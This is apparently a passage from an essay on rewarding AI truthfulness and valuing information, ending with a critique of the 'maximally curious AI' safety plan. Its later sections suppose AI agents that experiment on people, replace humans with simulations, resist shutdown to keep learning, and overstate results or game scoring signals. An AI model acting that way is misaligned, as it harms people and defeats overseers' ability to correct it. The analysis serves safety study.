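|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1, 0 or −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When the reward treated abstaining like a wrong answer, the model almost never abstained. With the three-way reward, its "truthfulness" score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. It also abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method answered correctly.

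The reward for abstaining sets how confident the model should be before it answers. A reward of −0.5 sets the threshold at 25%, and +0.5 sets it at 75%. As expected, the share of wrong answers in the experiments was lower with the higher threshold, at 15.8% compared with 26.9%. But an answer or abstention gives the user much less information than a stated probability. With a threshold of 50%, the user of an ideally trained model can't distinguish a guess made at 55% confidence from a near certainty.

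### Whether the report follows from the evidence

A reward for correct answers depends only on whether the agent's message is true, so an agent can search for documents, ignore them and still earn the reward by answering correctly from memory. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found that models trained to use search engines often do something like this. On HotpotQA, one of the better models made proper use of the search results in only 56% of the reasoning steps that followed a search.

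The VERITAS method adds two small rewards to the reward for a correct answer. One is for reasoning that follows from the retrieved documents, with a weight of 0.05, and the other is for an answer that follows from the reasoning, with a weight of 0.02. A language model with 14 billion parameters judges whether the reasoning follows from the documents. It was trained on 24,000 examples labelled by a larger model, and its judgments matched a human's on 46 of 50 test cases.

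On average across seven sets of questions, the share of reasoning steps faithful to the documents rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.5%. On one set that required several steps of reasoning, faithfulness rose only from 34.9% to 35.6%. Raising either weight above 0.05 made the answers worse, and so did introducing the rewards at the start of training. Xu and colleagues therefore trained for correct answers alone at first and added the other rewards gradually.

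If a document is wrong, a model that follows it faithfully will be wrong too. But a reader can then trace the mistake to that document, which they can't do when the model answers from memory and cites documents it hasn't used.

Reports on longer investigations are harder to check in this way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had agents invent a training method for language models, then compared their results with a recent human invention the agents had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, and their write-ups overstated the results. Others can check such a claim by running the method again, so a designer could ask the agent to forecast the result of the rerun and reward the forecast using a proper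 scoring rule.

### Honesty and truth-seeking

A proper rule gets an agent to report what it believes, but the agent may have formed that belief badly. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained mostly on church texts. A user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes around the Sun. A dishonest chatbot thinks Copernicus is probably right but says no to avoid angering the user. An honest one says no because it believes the Pope, who disagrees with Copernicus. A truth-seeking one judges that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's word, and replies that Copernicus may be right, depending on how well his theory predicts new observations.

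Payment after a checkable outcome would give the honest chatbot a reason to change how it forms beliefs, since it would keep losing. Many questions never get such an outcome. The post therefore defines truth-seeking by seven ways of failing at it:

- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- avoiding offence at the expense of accuracy
- repeating common wisdom
- reasoning towards what one already believes
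- reasoning towards what the user believes
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to test

Some of these can be measured without knowing the right answers. For example, a model is biased if its starting belief predicts which way its reasoning will shift that belief, since a Bayesian agent's starting belief would not predict this. To measure consistency, the researchers test how well a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to others. However, the chatbot that believes the Pope about everything could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

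For vagueness, they tried something close to the logarithmic payment, measuring how much a response helped another model predict relevant outside information, such as web search results. Vagueness was the only one of the seven for which they found no workable measure. Which responses helped varied from one predictor to another, and the scores didn't correlate with a public ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. The lack of correlation may not matter much, since users can prefer an answer that isn't true. The variation between predictors is more serious, because a response's score then depends on which model receives it. The researchers suspect that the predictors were responding to accidental similarities in wording.

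They also trained models on individual measures and tested them on the others. About half the time, training on one measure didn't improve another or made it worse. A Brier reward for forecasting real events improved forecasts of the same kind. The model became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It also became somewhat less inclined to avoid offence. Rewarding a model for mentioning more of the considerations that people had raised about a question improved its results on several measures. Training on this reward first and the Brier reward afterwards worked poorly, although the first seems to train a model to think of considerations and the second to weigh them.

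The accompanying software, TruthSeekingGym, lets others repeat such experiments. According to *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, it can train models on the same signals it uses to evaluate them. However, a model trained on a signal may learn to raise its score without seeking the truth any better. The researchers' best automated judge of conceptual questions gives scores that have a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings, but they do not know whether the judge would remain accurate if models were trained to get high scores from it.

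## Which truths are worth finding

A scoring rule can reward an agent for answering a question truthfully, but someone has to pick the question, and the number of bits in the answer is a poor guide to which one to pick. In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) pointed out that if losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally improbable, news of either carries the same number of bits. He argued that a theory based only on probabilities could never describe how much uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, because the consequences matter too.

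### What information is worth to a decision

Decision theorists measure the worth of information by how much it can be expected to improve a choice. If U(a) is the expected utility of an act a on present beliefs, and U(a|e) its expected utility after an observation e, then

value of information = Σ_e P(e) · max_a U(a|e) − max_a U(a)

The first term is what the decision maker expects from looking first and then choosing. The second is what they expect from choosing now.

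Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, carrying an umbrella counts as a loss of 1, and getting soaked counts as a loss of 10. Without a forecast, it is best to carry the umbrella, for a loss of 1, because leaving it at home has an expected loss of 3. With a perfect forecast, one carries it only on the 30% of days when it rains, so the expected loss falls to 0.3.

| Source | Bits it carries | Expected cost | Worth |
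|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Perfect forecast | 0.881 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Forecast that is right 80% of the time | 0.236 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Forecast that is right 75% of the time | 0.160 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss of a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coin toss carries the most bits but is worth nothing. The 75% forecast is also worth nothing, even though it is about the weather. When it predicts a dry day, the chance of rain is still 12.5%, high enough that one should take the umbrella anyway. With the 80% forecast, that chance falls to 9.7%, just low enough to justify leaving the umbrella at home, so this forecast has a small value.

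The worth of a forecast also depends on the stakes. If a soaking meant a loss of only 2, the best choice would be to leave the umbrella at home, with an expected loss of 0.6. The perfect forecast would then be worth 0.3, although it would still carry 0.881 bits of information.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its competitors' lowest bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard calculated how much the expected profit would rise if a clairvoyant revealed one or both of the unknown numbers.

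| What the clairvoyant reveals | Expected profit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | |
| The company's cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest competing bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Learning the competing bid is worth 27 times as much to the company as learning the cost, though it yields only one more bit of information. Measured in steps of a hundredth, the bid has about 200 possible values and the cost about 100. The bid is worth more because the company can act on it directly, by bidding just below it. If the company knows only the cost, it can avoid bidding too low, but it still doesn't know whether it will win. The two facts together are also worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so nobody can value facts one at a time and add up the results.

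These figures are upper limits on the value of any real study, since no study can provide more information than the imaginary clairvoyant would. Howard's company should pay an accountant much less than 1/96 to estimate its costs.

Bits do measure worth when a logarithmic scoring rule pays for a forecast, but anyone with other stakes will rank discoveries differently.

### Free evidence and its exceptions

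In the rain example, no source of information had a negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. One probability of the horse winning takes into account only that the champion jockey will ride it, while a second also takes into account many further facts. If a probability is simply a relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why everyone prefers to bet using the second.

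Good's answer was that a person who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't:

Σ_e P(e) · max_a U(a|e) ≥ max_a Σ_e P(e) · U(a|e)

The right side is the value of choosing now, because averaging U(a|e) over the possible observations gives U(a). The act that is best now is still available after every observation. Always taking it gives an expected utility equal to the right side, and switching when another act looks better can only raise that. The two sides are equal if a single act is best whatever the observation.

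Others found this before Good. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage. To these Torsell adds a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared a series of bets made with more and with less information.

The theorem concerns expected value, so information can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. On any day, there is a 6% chance that the 80% forecast wrongly predicts dry weather, and a person who ignored it would then have stayed dry. The expectation also uses the decision maker's own probabilities, so the theorem does not protect against a badly wrong model.

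Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out other assumptions. Observing something must not change it, as happens in a film where Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is. The decision maker must also be certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. For example, a prisoner who expects a brain parasite to reverse their every conclusion should refuse the evidence.

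Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives cases that break the rule even if the decision maker reasons perfectly. In the simplest, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first read a free summary that names the villain, but this would spoil the novel. In another, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence favouring either, and puts a dollar in that one. You can therefore expect to get the dollar. Then someone offers you a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents.

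In a third case, whether to accept free information depends on how the decision maker evaluates acts. Suppose a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, so it favours taking only the closed box. But if you looked inside first, the theory would tell you to take both boxes whatever you saw, so looking is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms and Schwarz both point out that a follower of this theory would therefore refuse a free look.

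Wheeler reports the usual Bayesian defence, that learning has a hidden downside in the apparent exceptions. That fits the crime novel, where the downside is the lost suspense. It fits the psychologist's boxes less well, because reading the note does no harm by itself. The loss comes from acting on the information when someone else has already relied on your not having it.

Good's theorem gives an agent with ordinary goals a reason to accept free evidence, but no reason to spend resources on evidence that cannot change what it does. An information-seeking agent would spend resources on evidence even when it cannot change what the agent does.

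### Trivial truths

Philosophers have a similar dispute about inquiry that serves no practical purpose. Epistemic value is their term for the value of cognitive successes such as true belief, knowledge and understanding. If true belief were the only thing with epistemic value, any truth would seem as good as any other. Ernest Sosa imagined scooping up a handful of sand at the beach and counting the grains. The count would be a new truth, but finding it hardly seems an achievement. *Epistemic Normativity* (Grimm, 2008) quotes Alvin Goldman, who asks who would want to know the 323rd entry in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas, or who came sixth in the women's breaststroke at the 1976 Olympics.

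Goldman responded by restricting epistemic value to true beliefs on "topics of interest". Grimm objects that this view can't explain what is wrong with sloppy thinking about dull topics. If you idly count the specks of dust on your desk, lose track, and settle on 18, your belief is badly founded even if it happens to be right. But if truths about dust have no value, and a belief is well founded only insofar as it serves something of value, then you haven't fallen short of any relevant standard by counting carelessly.

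Sosa's later work suggests a solution. One can judge whether a belief about dust is accurate and well founded without holding that anyone should have formed it, just as people can judge how well someone plays the card game whist without thinking that winning tricks matters, or recognise a good shot while hating guns. For a designer, this means specifying the standard of accuracy separately from the choice of subject, and a scoring rule supplies only the standard of accuracy.

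Other philosophers, such as Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch, hold that every true belief has some value, though other concerns usually outweigh it. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, replies that even an immortal person with unlimited time would find counting dust pointless. Grimm proposes instead that curiosity responds to questions of the form "Why this rather than that?" For example, people who see high and low tides want to know what causes the difference, but they aren't puzzled by a phone number.

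This describes much of science well, but it doesn't exclude trivia. The question "Why are there 53 specks on the desk rather than 54?" has the right form but is as dull as the count itself. Grimm himself quotes William Alston's remark that one can ask for an explanation of anything. We therefore need a further standard for which explanations are worth having.

Philip Kitcher looks for that standard in people's concerns. In a passage Grimm quotes, he says that the aim is to answer "the questions that matter to us", including those that matter only because they fascinate us. According to *Science and the Common Good*, a discussion of Kitcher's book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he concluded from this that there is no single standard of scientific significance, so the public should guide the research agenda through democratic deliberation. If he is right, no formula for curiosity can supply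 the agenda, because a question's significance depends partly on who is asking it.

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, thinks the argument starts from a mistaken assumption, that a true sentence about grains of sand contains as much truth as one about how stars form. "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter", and many short sentences contain several implicit claims. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting swigs. Inquirers may prefer the sentence about stars simply because it contains more truth.

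Treanor asks for a proper measure of amounts of truth before anyone revives the argument from trivial truths. Bits are one candidate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a coin tossed in 1800 landed heads or tails, and equally likely that Mars once had life or never did. Either answer would give them exactly one bit about the world, however many other beliefs it changed. Most people would still rather know about Mars, and not for any practical use. So if bits measure amounts of truth, the argument works after all.

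A defender of Treanor could say that bits are the wrong measure, because the answer about Mars would bear on many other questions. One could score each of those questions separately and add up the scores. But if ten sealed envelopes contain copies of the same answer, opening one yields one bit and settles ten questions, so the total would depend on how someone had divided the world into questions, which is also the problem with counting sentences.

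### Four ways to direct an agent's curiosity

Researchers have proposed several rewards that are more selective than information about everything. Each leaves the designer with a choice to make.

The oldest proposal is from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 suggested judging an experiment by the information it is expected to give about a chosen unknown quantity, θ. In the notation of the earlier sections, this is the mutual information I(θ; e). If θ is whether it will rain, a coin toss scores zero and the perfect forecast scores 0.881 bits.

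However, Lindley's reward is still the same for every bit of information about the chosen quantity. Suppose the designer sets θ to be the amount of rain in whole millimetres. On a rainy day, every amount from 1 to 16 is equally likely. One instrument predicts whether it will rain. Another predicts how much will fall if it rains, but not whether it will. The second gives 0.3 · 4 = 1.2 bits about θ, so an agent with Lindley's reward prefers it, although it is useless for deciding about the umbrella.

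Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy tied information to what it costs and what it is for. Their method, information-directed sampling (2014), is for an agent that must earn reward while it learns which action is best. It minimises the ratio

(expected regret)² / (expected information about which action is best)

Regret here is the reward the agent gives up by not taking the best action, and the agent wants a low ratio of squared regret to information gained. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Pulling either lever has an expected regret of 0.25 and gives 0.189 bits, a ratio of 0.33. Reading a dial that shows which lever is better gives no reward, so it has a regret of 0.75 for 1 bit, a ratio of 0.56. The agent is therefore better off pulling a lever. If the probabilities are 0.55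 and 0.45, a pull gives so little information that its ratio is 0.35, while the dial's is 0.30, so the dial is better. The full method can also randomise between the two, which lowers the ratio further.

This agent ignores coin tosses and rainfall amounts unless knowing them helps it choose what to do. But whoever defines its reward still has to decide what matters.

An agent may not even need to find the best action. Dilip Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) let the agent aim for one that is good enough, by seeking the least information that keeps its expected regret within a limit D. Suppose a machine has 1,024 settings, each equally likely to be the best. Identifying the best setting takes 10 bits. If any setting within eight steps of the best is acceptable, the agent can divide the settings into 64 groups of 16 and choose the middle of the group that contains the best, which takes only 6 bits.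 The designer now chooses D as well as the reward. In a very complex world, the choice of D may matter more than the choice of θ, because the agent could never learn everything that might slightly improve its actions.

Schmidhuber instead looked for a measure of interest that needs no external reward. His earlier curiosity reward was for improving predictions. He later extended the idea to compression, so that an experience is interesting to the extent that it lets the agent find a shorter description of everything it has recorded.

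interest = (bits needed before learning) − (bits needed after learning)

For example, a thousand random decimal digits take 3,322 bits to store, and studying them can't reduce that number. The first thousand digits of π look just as random, but an agent that discovers a 500-bit program that generates them saves 2,822 bits, after which the digits hold no further interest.

This measure agrees with many of the philosophers' judgements. An agent can hardly compress a phone directory, because no rule gives a person's number from their name. It can compress a year of hourly tide readings a great deal once it has related them to the Moon and the Sun. Compression progress therefore rewards much the same discoveries as those that answer Grimm's question, "Why this rather than that?"

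The number of bits a discovery saves in compressing the agent's records doesn't measure its importance. Learning whether a vaccine works might save one bit, while solving a well-designed number puzzle might save thousands. An agent that could write its own puzzles, or get others to write them, might never look at anything else. The designer also determines what the agent records and which patterns its compressor can find, so two agents with the same reward formula can seek very different information.

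| Reward | What the designer chooses | What it can still reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a chosen quantity | The quantity | Details that affect no decision |
| Information relative to regret | The reward | Anything a badly chosen reward favours |
| Enough information to act well | The reward and the tolerance | The same, up to the tolerance |
| Compression progress | The data and the compressor | Intricate but useless patterns |

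### The case for a maximally curious AI

These choices bear on Elon Musk's approach to AI safety. Musk founded the company xAI in 2023 and described its approach in an online discussion, which the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) quotes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*. Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligent AI if he could, but did not think that was realistic. He thought the next best thing was to make an AI "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would favour humanity, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

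Musk thought this better than programming an AI with a morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because a system trained to be good might become the opposite. This second danger is called the Waluigi effect, after a video-game character who is the reverse of the hero Luigi. Musk offered his idea as the best he could come up with, without claiming to have proved it.

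The proposal combines truth-seeking with curiosity. An AI can be truth-seeking in the sense that it reasons carefully and tells people what it finds, as some of the training methods in the previous section encourage, without caring whether it learns more. Musk's safety argument needs the AI to value knowledge for its own sake. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* starts from this distinction. People most often want truths because truths help them predict and so achieve their other goals, but a child who loves dinosaurs doesn't learn about them for that reason. If an AI wanted truths only to achieve other goals, its treatment of people would depend on those goals, which curiosity does not supply.

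### Whether it would protect people

Alexander liked the aim but thought the plan would fail. One of his objections is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity is usually bad for the flies. An agent has a reason to study whatever interests it, but studying something may or may not involve looking after it. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep half of humanity happy and use the other half as a control group.

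The theory of information-seeking agents supports this objection. Suppose people in a town who drink from the river fall ill more often than those who don't. Either a chemical in the water makes them ill, or poverty both makes them ill and leaves them with no other water. If the two hypotheses predict the same records, watching the town yields no information about which is true. Giving the chemical to half the town at random could settle the question, providing up to one bit of information. An information-seeking agent prefers the experiment because its utility doesn't include harm to the subjects. It would use a harmless method instead only if it could learn as much that way with as little time and effort.

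Interest in a subject also fades as there is less left to learn about it. Alexander points out that scientists have built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen and, once they knew, went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats swim before they drown. An information-seeking agent whose prior has finite entropy would likewise find less and less to learn about people.

Suppose people would teach the agent 8 bits this year if left alone, and that amount would halve each year. An instrument built in their place would yield one bit a year for a century. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, its readings are worth about 63 bits, and each year of delay reduces that by about 0.63 bits. The agent therefore waits through the fourth year, when people still teach it one bit, and builds the instrument in the fifth, when they would teach it only half a bit. *More on Some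 of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point without numbers, arguing that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all would be lethal because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way of producing truths.

A better argument for Musk's side than the comparison with Mars is that extinction is irreversible, and an agent that isn't sure what it will want to know later has a reason to keep its options open. By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, keeping an option can't lower the agent's expected utility if keeping it takes no resources. The universe is also large, so a curious AI could build its instruments elsewhere.

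That reply is sound but incomplete, because people use land and energy, and they might switch the AI off or build a rival. An information-seeking agent protects itself when that helps it learn, so it would weigh this against the value of keeping people. It could also have reason to preserve a source of information without having reason to keep it in good condition. A small captive population, frozen tissue and detailed records might preserve most of its options for learning from people later.

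Alexander expects a curious superintelligence to go further by scanning everyone, discarding the originals and running simulations that use few resources. This argument is weaker, because a simulation can reveal only what follows from the scans and its built-in rules. It could not replace people if the scans left out something the agent still wanted to know. But an AI might judge a rough simulation good enough for its remaining questions.

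Whether people are more interesting than Mars, or anything else, depends on how we measure interest. An entropy-seeking agent can find a screen of random patterns more interesting than either, and the screen takes fewer resources to maintain. An information-seeking agent loses interest in people once it knows the rules they follow, even if their individual lives remain unpredictable. An agent that seeks compression progress loses interest when it stops finding patterns. Any of these agents might begin by studying humanity closely, but none has a lasting reason to put people first.

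A designer could, for instance, give extra weight to information about human beings. The agent would then study people for longer, but it would not treat them more kindly. Alexander imagines an AI that found fingerprints the most complex thing about people and everything else about them dull. It might grow trillions of human fingers in vats.

### Whether anyone could build it

Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal, or any other particular goal. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons might want to understand the universe, or it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, an AI with the second goal could achieve it by emptying the solar system, because there would be no atoms left to locate. Another AI might be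 curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would make the world more complicated.

The first of these goals resembles that of the prediction-seeking agent, which prefers a world with nothing left to predict. An information-seeking agent gains nothing from emptying the solar system. The exact theory can therefore rule out some of Alexander's cases, but only for an agent that has the stated utility. It doesn't provide a way to give a trained system that utility, which is the difficulty he describes.

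He sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to oppose Nazism, and in his experience the model refuses to praise Hitler and never switches to admiring him. He adds that the effect, if real, would also threaten Musk's plan, because a maximally curious AI could turn into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

Directing an AI's curiosity also raises a question similar to Musk's about whose morality to use. Every method required someone to choose a quantity, a reward or a compressor, so somebody's judgement of what is interesting would shape what the AI did. Alexander says that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, but indirectly and in a way he could not take back.

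Alexander would rather have AI systems that follow orders. Someone who controls such a system can tell it to be maximally curious and, if it starts dissecting people, tell it to stop. An AI built to value only knowledge would have no reason to obey. Obedience makes mistakes easier to correct, but it gives power to whoever issues the orders, which Alexander thinks Musk was trying to avoid. He hopes many people would have such systems and keep one another in check, as governments do now.

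Alexander does not object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as that isn't the whole plan for keeping it safe. Human researchers are often very curious, but institutions still require them to get consent and forbid some experiments outright. A designer could likewise forbid an information-seeking agent to run certain experiments, however much it would learn from them. The agent would then leave some questions about people unanswered, and the designer would have to decide in advance which harms to rule out.
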